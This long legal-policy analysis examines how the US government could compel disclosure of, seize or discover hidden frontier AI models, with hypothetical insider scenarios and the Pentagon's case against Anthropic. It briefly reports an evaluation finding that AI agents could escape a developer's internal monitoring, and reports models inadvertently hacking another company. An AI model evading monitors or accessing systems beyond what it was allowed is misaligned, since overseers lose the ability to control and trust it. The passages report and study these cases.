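President Roosevelt used an earlier version of this clause in 1944 to take over the Kentucky plants of a company that made radio tubes. He cited a labor disturbance that threatened the war effort. His order was at issue in *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (1944), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky. Today's clause applies when a company fails to carry out an order, and it does not mention labor disputes.

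The other law is *Industrial mobilization*, 10 U.S.C. § 4882, which older commentary cites as § 2538, its number until 2022. It applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". The president can order necessary products from a company and, if the company refuses, seize a plant that makes, or could readily be converted to make, arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". Software the military depends on could reasonably count as a supply, and in a real war few judges would dispute that a data center is a plant. In peacetime, a president would first have to say that war was imminent, which could alarm an adversary.

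Under both laws, the president can take something only after he has placed an order for it and the company has refused. The company therefore gets a warning, and officials must be able to describe what they want, as they must under Title I.

### Radio devices and patents

After proclaiming a national emergency, the president can use section 606(c) of the Communications Act to shut down certain devices or let an agency use them. The power covers radio stations and any device that emits radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and "is suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added that language in 1951 because an enemy might navigate by American signals.

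Bullock and colleagues think the definition could technically cover many modern computers, though some data centers may fall outside it because they send data through optical fiber. They consider the power unlikely to be used for AI oversight. Even their technical reading seems too broad, because AI chips emit some radio noise but nobody uses it to navigate. The government's wartime procedures in the Code of Federal Regulations deal with frequencies and radio stations. A court applying the major questions doctrine could easily reject a reading that used a rule about radio beacons to give the government control over every data center.

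Section 606(d) requires a less strained reading. During a war or threat of war, the president can close facilities for "wire communication". He might use this power to cut a data center's lines to the outside world, which would stop a model from breaking into distant networks while leaving the chips in place.

The last candidate, *Patent and copyright cases* (28 U.S.C. § 1498), covers the use of inventions and creative works, not possession of property. If the government or its contractor uses a patented invention without permission, the owner's remedy is to sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". Copyright owners are in much the same position. The Pentagon could therefore have a contractor train a model with a patented method and pay the owner afterwards.

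Section 1498 does not let officials enter a building to collect a file, and it does not mention trade secrets. It is unclear whether copyright protects weights, because American copyright requires a human author and software sets the weights. If it does, the section could matter when officials already have a lawful copy, such as one a developer installed on a classified network. The government might keep using that copy after the contract ended and argue that the developer could claim only money.

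### What the government would owe

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In the steel case, Justice William Douglas wrote that the government owes compensation even if it keeps a plant for only a week. He added that since only Congress can raise the money, only Congress can authorize the seizure.

A developer might not be compensated for an illegal seizure. In the steel case, Black noted that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover in the Court of Claims when officials had taken their property unlawfully. That doubt was one reason to decide the case quickly, and it would give a developer good reason to seek an injunction at once.

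In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation for taking them. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had objected that the Environmental Protection Agency was disclosing its test data and using them to assess competitors' products. The Court held that the agency might owe compensation for data Monsanto submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted after Congress changed the terms, because by then the company knew what it was agreeing to. A developer that voluntarily gave officials a model on terms allowing them to keep a copy would face the same obstacle to compensation.

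*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal program that required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one year. Eight justices agreed that this was a taking, and that the government must pay for personal property as it would for land. The government argued that growers who disliked the rule could sell their grapes for other uses. Chief Justice Roberts answered that the government may attach conditions to a benefit such as permission to sell a dangerous pesticide, as in *Monsanto*, but that selling raisins is not a benefit of that kind.

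A model that can break into a power grid is more like the pesticide. But no federal law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so officials have no permission to offer in exchange for a developer's secrets. If Congress created a licensing system, it could probably require developers to disclose some secrets as a condition of a license, without compensation.

Courts usually award fair market value, and they measure what the owner lost rather than what the government gained. A secret model has no market price, so the two sides would bring experts who value it by different methods. Suppose the government seized the model in version A, where the company's leaders are hiding it, and erased all the company's copies. Every figure in this table is invented.

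| Method | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to rebuild | $0.6 billion for the final training run + $0.9 billion for failed runs and experiments + $0.3 billion for staff and data | $1.8 billion |
| Lost income | $4 billion of extra profit after one year and $2 billion after two, discounted at 25 percent a year: 4 ÷ 1.25 + 2 ÷ 1.25² | $4.48 billion |

The government would prefer the first method and would try to exclude the failed runs, halving the total to $0.9 billion. The company would prefer the second, but it would have to prove future profits from a product it had never sold. If rivals were likely to catch up after one year, the second year's profit would disappear and the value would fall to $3.2 billion.

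If officials took only a copy and kept it secret, the company could go on using the model and might lose only its sales to the government. At $300 million a year for two years, those sales would be worth about $430 million by the second method. The government would therefore have a strong financial reason to copy a model rather than seize the original.

Taking over a whole company could cost the government much more. During the Second World War, the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha for more than three years. The Supreme Court held in 1949 that the owner's compensation had to reflect lost customers as well as rent for the building. An AI developer whose customers left during a seizure could make a similar claim.

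### Running a model after seizing it

To take the model away from the company in version A, agents would have to secure the data centers in Oregon and Ohio at the same time, then confirm that none of the forty people who know about the model had kept a copy. They might also find that the weights were encrypted. If they missed one copy, the government would have paid for the model, but someone else would still have it.

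To use a seized model, the government would also need chips, electricity, software and people who understand the model. Truman's seizure of the steel mills worked while it lasted because the managers and steelworkers stayed on the job. When the Supreme Court ended the seizure, the workers went on strike for 53 days. AI researchers who objected to a seizure could resign immediately, and rivals would be eager to hire them. The Thirteenth Amendment, which forbids involuntary servitude, would make it hard for the government to force them to stay.

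After a seizure, a small team of engineers could probably keep a finished model running, especially with the company's software and documentation. Improving it or training a successor would be much harder without the original staff, and a model that nobody improves soon falls behind newer ones. Seizure is therefore better suited to stopping a model, or using it for a few months, than to taking over a research program.

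### An ordinary search warrant

If investigators suspect a crime, they can ask a judge for a search warrant. The judge can issue one on probable cause, which means a fair probability that agents will find evidence of a crime in a particular place. A warrant does not require a war, an emergency or someone's refusal to obey an earlier order. It must describe what agents may search and take, but it can cover computers and files, and agents may copy whole drives and sort through them later.

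The two engineers in version B, who copied the weights and told their employer that the run had failed, have probably committed trade-secret theft, a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Agents could serve a warrant on the cloud provider, and a judge could forbid the provider from warning its customers. The provider would hand over a copy of the files while the engineers kept trading shares. Agents could then arrest the engineers and eventually return the model to the company that owns it. No emergency statute provides a method as fast or as secret, but investigators would first need a reason to suspect the engineers.

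Keeping a model secret, as the company does in version A, is not a crime. The company's claim that an older model is its best may have misled federal customers, but a judge could dismiss that as ordinary sales talk. But if the chief executive lied when answering a section 705 survey, agents could get a warrant for the test results, and perhaps for a copy of the model as evidence of what it can do. In version C, a plan to send the weights to the foreign fund without a required export license could justify a warrant before the transfer.

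Seizing property with a warrant also costs the government little. In 2008, a federal appeals court held that the government owed nothing to an innocent drug distributor whose medicines expired while prosecutors kept them as evidence. But agents take evidence to prove a crime. If officials instead used a seized model to search the power grid for flaws, its owner could argue that they were using private property for a public purpose and had to pay for it. The owner can also ask a judge to order the property returned once the government no longer needs it.

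### Proposals for public ownership

In 2026, politicians began to discuss making the public an owner of AI companies by law or by agreement. On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, appoint directors and pay dividends to Americans, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Three days later, President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already been privately suggesting a government stake to officials.

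Sanders would take the shares without paying for them. His lawyers would rely on Congress's broad power to tax, while the companies would cite *Horne* and argue that a tax on a few firms, payable in half their stock, is really a seizure. The companies could also invoke the constitutional rule that Congress must divide "direct" taxes among the states by population. Trump could avoid most of these disputes by negotiating for shares. The Cato Institute estimates that his administration already holds stakes in about 20 companies, including Intel. A company that voluntarily sells shares has no claim for a taking, though the June export letter might lead a developer to doubt that it was free to refuse.

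Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that publicly owned models could serve democratic values instead of corporate profit. Waiting for investors to lose interest would also make the purchase cheaper, because compensation follows market value, but taxpayers would then be buying companies that investors had decided were not worth funding. OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, and Lichtenberg describes a public stake in such companies as a dressed-up bailout.

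David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, objects for a different reason. He wrote that nationalization would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward" and could end in Chinese-style social control. More harshly, he called Senator Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). A government that owns half a developer also has a financial reason to regulate it leniently. Sacks's warning seems to apply more to Sanders's controlling stake than to a few nonvoting shares, but a small stake can grow.

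The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. The warning applies here because the 2026 proposals are mostly about money. *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, a critical commentary from the free-market think tank CEI, describes the new question as who owns AI and the wealth it generates. A government worried about a dangerous model would care more about who controls the weights in a crisis.

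Public ownership could still help officials learn about a hidden model. Directors generally have a legal right to inspect a company's records, so a public director in version A could ask for a list of every training run without a subpoena. But the chief executive has told only two other directors about the model, and could try to hide it from a public director too. In version B, a public director would read the same log as everyone else, and that log records the run as a failure.

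## Finding a capability nobody has reported

Officials can't demand information about, license or seize a hidden model until they know it exists. They might learn of it from a legally required report, a test the developer agreed to, records of chips and electricity, an employee or an intelligence agency. A careful insider could evade any of these methods, but they all work better in version A, where about forty people know the secret, than in version B, where only two engineers do.

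### Reports that the law requires

Since Trump revoked the 2023 reporting order, no general federal rule has required developers to tell the government what they train. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest to such a rule. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California carries out the law will affect AI regulation well beyond the state.

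The company in version A might have to send California a summary, but only if the hidden model itself exceeded the threshold. If it sent nothing, it would risk a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the value of the secret. In version B, the company has nothing to summarize. Even if it discovered the theft, SB 53 might not require a report, because the law counts stolen weights as a safety incident only when someone is injured or killed as a result.

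Members of Congress have proposed several federal disclosure requirements. A June House bill would make developers report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). Neither had become law by early December.

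### What companies choose to tell

Federal testers see some models early because developers let them. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. By October, the White House also had an accord with six developers and a task force to carry it out, as Daws reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026). Under arrangements like these and the voluntary review framework from August, the developer decides which model to hand over. The company in version A could submit its older model, and the testers could measure it perfectly without learning that a better one existed.

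Voluntary disclosure worked in one very serious case. On December 2, federal agencies announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography now in use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). (The agencies use SI to mean superintelligence.) Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to make public and when.

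Officials learned of these weaknesses because two companies decided to tell them. There is no public evidence that officials had found the weaknesses themselves or had known to ask about them. Outsiders cannot check how promptly the companies told officials, because they are withholding the exact dates as well as their methods.

Even with the companies' help, the government struggled to explain the danger. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, but a statement it issued with two other federal bodies that day found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm people down.

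Both companies had good reasons to come forward. They depend on the same cryptography as everyone else, and if they had kept quiet, a rival or a foreign laboratory might have found the flaws and used them. The chief executive in version A, who consults the hidden model before negotiating with competitors, has a reason to keep quiet, because a way to read other people's messages is most useful while nobody else knows about it.

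### Chips and electricity

Training a model leaves physical traces. Officials can ask chipmakers how many chips a company bought and ask a utility how much power the company's buildings use. They can also photograph an industrial site from the air without a warrant, under the Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States*.

Suppose the company in version A owns 300,000 AI chips and can show that 270,000 of them serve customers, train its public models or do ordinary research. If the other 30,000 each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 96 days. An auditor who found those 30,000 chips unaccounted for would know to ask about them. But the company could account for them falsely by recording the secret run as ordinary research. The auditor could not detect this from electricity use, because a chip uses about as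 much power training a secret model as training a public one.

Using a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. To hold two terabytes of weights, the engineers in version B need eleven chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, so they can rent two ordinary eight-chip servers. The cloud provider sees only a small consulting firm that pays its bills. The original training run appears in their employer's records, but the employer has an innocent explanation, because experiments often fail.

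### Tips and intelligence leads

In version A, the most likely source is an employee. If each of forty people had a 2 percent chance of talking to officials in a given year, the chance that at least one would talk is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55 percent. For the two engineers it is about 4 percent. The 2 percent is invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, which colleagues who own stock in the same company do not. But the chance of a disclosure clearly depends heavily on how many people know.

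The law gives such an employee limited protection. A federal trade-secret statute gives immunity to a person who confidentially tells an official a trade secret, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and keeping a powerful model secret is not a violation. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. That might cover the safety testers in version A, but probably not a programmer who is merely uneasy.

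A draft federal bill would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The think tank IFP also wants Congress to protect them by law. In the meantime, an official who hears a rumor can send a section 705 subpoena to an employee who is nervous about talking, so that she owes her employer no damages for answering.

Intelligence agencies mostly watch foreigners. In version A, they might overhear foreign hackers discussing a model they had found on the company's network. In version B, no foreigner knows about the model. A stock-market regulator might notice the engineers' profits first, but regulators look for suspicious trades just before company news, and a model that trades well on public information would not fit that pattern.

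### How much the company itself can see

A company can report only what it knows about its own systems. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published a test of how well OpenAI monitored the AI agents working inside the company, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. METR found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). It estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated the fixes.

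The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner.

METR tested whether software agents could avoid notice, not whether employees could steal weights, so its findings are only indirect evidence about version B. They suggest that an honest chief executive may give officials an incomplete answer. Once the engineers had moved the weights to rented servers, their employer could not have seen what they did there, however good its monitoring was.

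### What a subpoena can demand

Officials with a lead would probably start with an administrative subpoena, which an agency issues without first asking a judge. The Supreme Court set the basic test in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), after salt producers objected to reporting on whether they were obeying an order about their business practices. The Court held that an agency may investigate because it suspects the law is being violated "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not." But the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

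This test favors the government, but a vague demand could still fail it. A company could resist a demand for records about "any dangerous AI" much more easily than a demand for a list of training runs above a stated size since a stated date. The government would find it harder to defend its authority to ask, because section 705 allows questions only to enforce or administer the Defense Production Act.

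Surprise inspections are legally riskier. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for hotel owners to refuse to show police their guest registers on the spot, because owners must first have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. The Court said it had found only four industries so closely regulated that different rules apply: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. An inspector without a warrant therefore could not have the manager of the Oregon data center punished for refusing entry.

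In *Patel*, the Court suggested that an officer who suspects tampering could guard a hotel's register until a hearing. This works for a paper register but is much less useful for a file that someone can copy or delete from another state.

### Who may refuse to answer

The Fifth Amendment protects people, but not companies, from being forced to testify against themselves in a criminal case, and it does not let executives withhold company records. Randy Braswell, the president and sole shareholder of two small companies, refused to give a grand jury their records because doing so might incriminate him. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he had to hand them over because he held them on the companies' behalf. But prosecutors could not tell a jury that he had personally handed them over.

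Individuals have more protection for their own papers, but it covers the act of handing them over rather than the contents. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Court held that the Fifth Amendment does not protect what a person wrote if nobody forced him to write it. Handing the papers over can still count as testimony, because he thereby admits that they exist, that he has them and that they are genuine. If the government already knows all this, the admission is a "foregone conclusion" and he must comply.

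Webster Hubbell, a former senior Justice Department official, produced 13,120 pages of documents in response to a broad subpoena after prosecutors gave him immunity for producing them. Prosecutors then used the documents to bring new charges against him. In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), the Supreme Court held that they could not, because they had relied on Hubbell to find and sort papers they had not known he had.

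The privilege therefore gives the most protection when officials know little about what a person has, which is a serious problem when they are looking for a hidden model. An engineer could probably resist a subpoena for "every AI model in your possession", but she would have a weaker case if officials already knew which file she had and which account held it. State supreme courts disagree about whether officials can make a suspect reveal a password, so if the file is encrypted, her protection may depend on where she lives.

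The government can overcome the privilege against self-incrimination by granting immunity. The witness must then answer, but prosecutors cannot use the testimony, or anything they learn from it, against her. An administration might grant immunity if it wanted the model more than a conviction.

### Compelled speech and false answers

A company could also object that the First Amendment protects it from having to speak. Courts have been most receptive to this argument when a law demands opinions. In 2024, the federal appeals court for the western states blocked a California requirement that online services assess how they might expose children to harmful content, even though the assessments went to the state rather than the public. But in 2011, the federal appeals court in Washington let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) confidentially collect a list of an investment manager's holdings.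 Officials would therefore be safer asking where a company keeps its weights and how a model scored on a test than asking whether the model might spread persuasive falsehoods.

Lying to an agency is more dangerous than refusing to answer. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years, even if the statement was just a false "no" and was not made under oath. The same law covers concealing a material fact, but generally only if the person has a legal duty to reveal it. The chief executive in version A does not commit this crime by saying nothing when nobody has asked.

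Officials who do ask have to word their questions carefully. In a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one, which was true, but he had also had a personal account. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction because the lawyer should have pressed him for a direct answer. If an official asked an executive whether the company had anything better than its best product, the executive could avoid the question by making true statements about that product.

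### One subpoena in versions A and B

Suppose an anonymous caller tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that a developer has a model that can break into networks by itself. BIS sends the company a section 705 subpoena as part of a cyber-defense study. The subpoena requires a list of every training run above 10^24 operations since January 2025, including failed runs, along with the logs, test results and location of any weights. The company has thirty days to answer.

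In version A, the company's lawyers would object that BIS had exceeded its authority and asked for too much. A judge might narrow the request for logs but would probably enforce the rest. The chief executive could not withhold the company's records by claiming they incriminated him. He could refuse to testify only if he faced a real risk of prosecution. Hiding the model is not a crime, so he would have to point to something else, such as what he had told federal customers about the older model. If he did refuse, the company would have to find someone else to answer for it.

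Answering truthfully would also mean telling more lawyers and record-keepers about the model. If the chief executive had the test results deleted instead, he could face up to twenty years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation. His best option would be to delay, because the company could keep using the model for months while a judge considered its objections, and BIS would end up with only a description of the model.

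In version B, the company might answer within a week and sincerely list the run as a failure. It would commit no crime, because it would not know that the answer was misleading. But if the engineers told the company's lawyers that the run had failed, knowing that the lawyers would repeat this to BIS, prosecutors could charge the engineers with causing a false statement.

An alert official might wonder why a run that used months of expensive computing time had left no results, and ask to question the people in charge of it. The engineers could invoke the Fifth Amendment, but doing so would make the official more curious and would probably lead their employer to start investigating too.

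BIS might be able to subpoena the cloud provider for the name and payment details behind the engineers' account, but it would first have to know which provider and account to ask about. Investigators would normally need a warrant to get the files. The engineers also weakened their position by renting the servers through a consulting firm. If the firm is a corporation, *Braswell* applies, and whichever of them keeps its records must hand over the rental contract and perhaps the weights. If it is only a trade name that one of them uses, she can claim the privilege as an individual.

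### Reporting how AI builds AI

A regular reporting duty would not depend on an anonymous caller. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (October 26, 2026), DiMolfetta reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The month before, leading developers had disclosed that AI was increasingly building its own successors, according to Barrett's *AI is now building its own successor* (2026).

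*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a detailed scheme of this kind, modeled on the reports that public companies file with the SEC. Developers would report confidentially every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change in how far AI had automated their research. The reports would rely on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous research and the share of AI output that a person examines. A developer would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone.

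The blueprint covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A single large run would bring the whole developer under the blueprint, and it would then have to report on its automated research generally, even if its hidden model had taken less computing power to train.

The scheme suits version A well, because the company's staff use the hidden model to write code and design its successor. That work would show up in the quarterly figures, and a sudden jump in them might require a report within days. The company might explain the jump without describing the model, but the regulator could then send examiners. To keep the secret, the chief executive would need employees willing to produce false figures every quarter.

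The reports would reveal much less about a model that a company used only for trading or negotiation. They would miss what the engineers in version B do on servers their employer does not know about. The duty to keep records could still help expose those engineers if the regulator applied it to logs of failed training runs.

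## How these powers could be abused, and what would limit them

The better officials get at finding hidden models, the more it matters what they may do with them. Critics of presidential power can make an argument with five premises:

1. The statutes are so broad that a president can find one to fit almost any demand.
2. He can keep many of his orders secret.
3. Judges defer to him when he cites national security.
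4. Companies often give in to a threat, so no order ever reaches a judge.
5. A model that the government obtains ends up at the president's disposal.

If all five premises are true, a power strong enough to take a secret advantage from an insider would give a president the same advantage. The best evidence so far is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which supports some of these premises much better than others.

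### The supply-chain-risk label

On February 27, 2026, three days after threatening Anthropic with the Defense Production Act (DPA), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. He signed the formal determination on March 3, relying on two procurement laws.

The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from the military's national-security computer systems. Under its definition, a supplier poses a risk if an adversary could use its products to sabotage such a system, maliciously add functions nobody wants or "otherwise subvert" it. The secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and must notify Congress, but does not have to warn the company.

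The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers risks from "any person", not just an adversary, including the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. A company normally gets 30 days to respond, but an agency can act before hearing from the company if it finds an urgent national-security interest. Hegseth used this exception while giving the military six months to stop using Claude.

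Officials had hardly used either law. In *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) found one publicly reported order, issued in September 2025 against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. The order applied only to intelligence agencies' contracts.

Hegseth's announcement went well beyond both laws. He declared that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google are military contractors, and they supply the computing power that Anthropic runs on. Taken literally, the announcement would have turned a rule about what the Pentagon buys into one that shut down much of the company. Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that Congress passed a statute when it wanted comparable limits on the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

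### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. The other case went to Judge Rita Lin in California, who blocked the measures on March 26 and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing them. She also found that they had denied the company a fair chance to respond and had exceeded their authority under § 3252.

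The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, dated March 2, three days after Hegseth's announcement. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before installing it.

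By the summer, government lawyers had stopped defending most of that theory and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. That left distrust of the company, which Michael attributed in his memo partly to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Officials did not act as if they feared a saboteur. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about their contract talks: "I think we are very close here." In April, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. At a hearing, the judge asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

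Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that President Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

### The appeals ruling

A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion.

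The main dispute was whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, writes in its analysis *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that Katsas read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. Under those definitions, a supplier's reasons do not matter, so Anthropic's control over what the military could do with Claude was enough to establish a supply-chain risk.

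Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). She thought Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor is a risk if it is willing and able to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different meaning.

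Henderson's reading seems better. "Manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and judges usually read the last item in such a list in light of the others. The majority's practical concern is still serious, because a commander who needs a supplier's permission has a problem even if the supplier means well. Michael said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. But the Pentagon could solve that problem by buying a different model, as Anthropic's lawyer argued (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

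The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible because the statutes use different words, but their views of the Constitution are harder to reconcile. Lin thought officials were punishing a critic. Katsas found no constitutional violation and viewed the secretary as balancing the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

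On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks they will probably agree to rehear it, because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling against the wider boycott still stands.

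### Broad laws and deferential judges

In March, Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted that the designation would fail in court. They were right about § 3252 but so far wrong about the 2018 law, even though Congress passed it with companies such as Huawei and the Russian firm Kaspersky in mind. The September outcome is a small reason to doubt that judges will read an old security statute narrowly.

The ruling still helps a president less than it might appear to, because Katsas upheld a decision about what the Pentagon puts in its own systems, where the government has always had wide discretion. An order to hand over a model concerns what a company does with its own property, and the steel and tariff cases are much closer precedents for that. A president has many ways to hurt a company that does business with the government but far fewer ways to take what it owns, so the claim that he can find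 a statute for any demand is only partly true.

Judges differ in how much they defer to the government, as the two Anthropic cases show. Lin blocked one designation 27 days after Hegseth announced it. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the parallel designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference during an active military conflict. A group of 149 former judges had told the court that ordinary judicial review has no "national security" exception, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that wrote their brief.

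Judges need time to decide a case, even when they are willing to rule against a president. The Washington court expedited Anthropic's case and still took more than six months to decide it. Officials who had obtained a hidden model could have used it for almost anything during that time.

### What officials can keep secret

Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media, and Hegseth accused it there of "arrogance". Those posts became some of the best evidence of retaliation. An official who disliked a company just as much, but kept quiet about it and wrote a careful technical memo before acting, would have been much harder to beat in court.

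Secrecy is a better-founded worry for the June export letter and the unpublished review framework that followed. Maldonado notes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that officials presented their evidence against Fable 5 orally.

Trump's June 2 executive order on AI does not define the "trusted partners" who get early access to a powerful model, or specify how long that early access may last. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* concludes that a model might stay indefinitely with the government and a few favored firms. The leading developers could welcome that arrangement because it also keeps out competitors.

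### Threats in place of orders

In October, Michael said in an interview that the government would use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that did not cooperate. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* identifies him as a member of Trump's "super intelligence" task force. Executives had good reason to believe him, because he had written the memo behind the Anthropic designation and the June letter had already shown what an export control could do to a developer.

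A threat does not always work. Anthropic refused in February to change its contract and lost its government business. But the label harmed the company before any court had ruled on it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

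The law offers some protection. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech. A developer could try to use that ruling against a threat like Hegseth's. The ruling would help less against a threat like Michael's, because an official who demands early access to a model, or more cooperation with testers, can say he does not care what the company thinks or publishes. The developer would also have to sue officials whose goodwill it needs for its next release.

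Threats of this kind work best on companies with government contracts, foreign customers or a stock-market listing to protect. An insider who sells nothing and keeps the capability secret has little to lose. In version A, where a company's leaders are hiding their best model, the company sells an older model to federal agencies, so a supply-chain label would cost it some revenue. A label would probably not affect the two engineers in version B, who secretly copied their employer's weights, or the small firm in version C, which is partly owned by a foreign fund and has no federal contracts.

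### A model at the president's disposal

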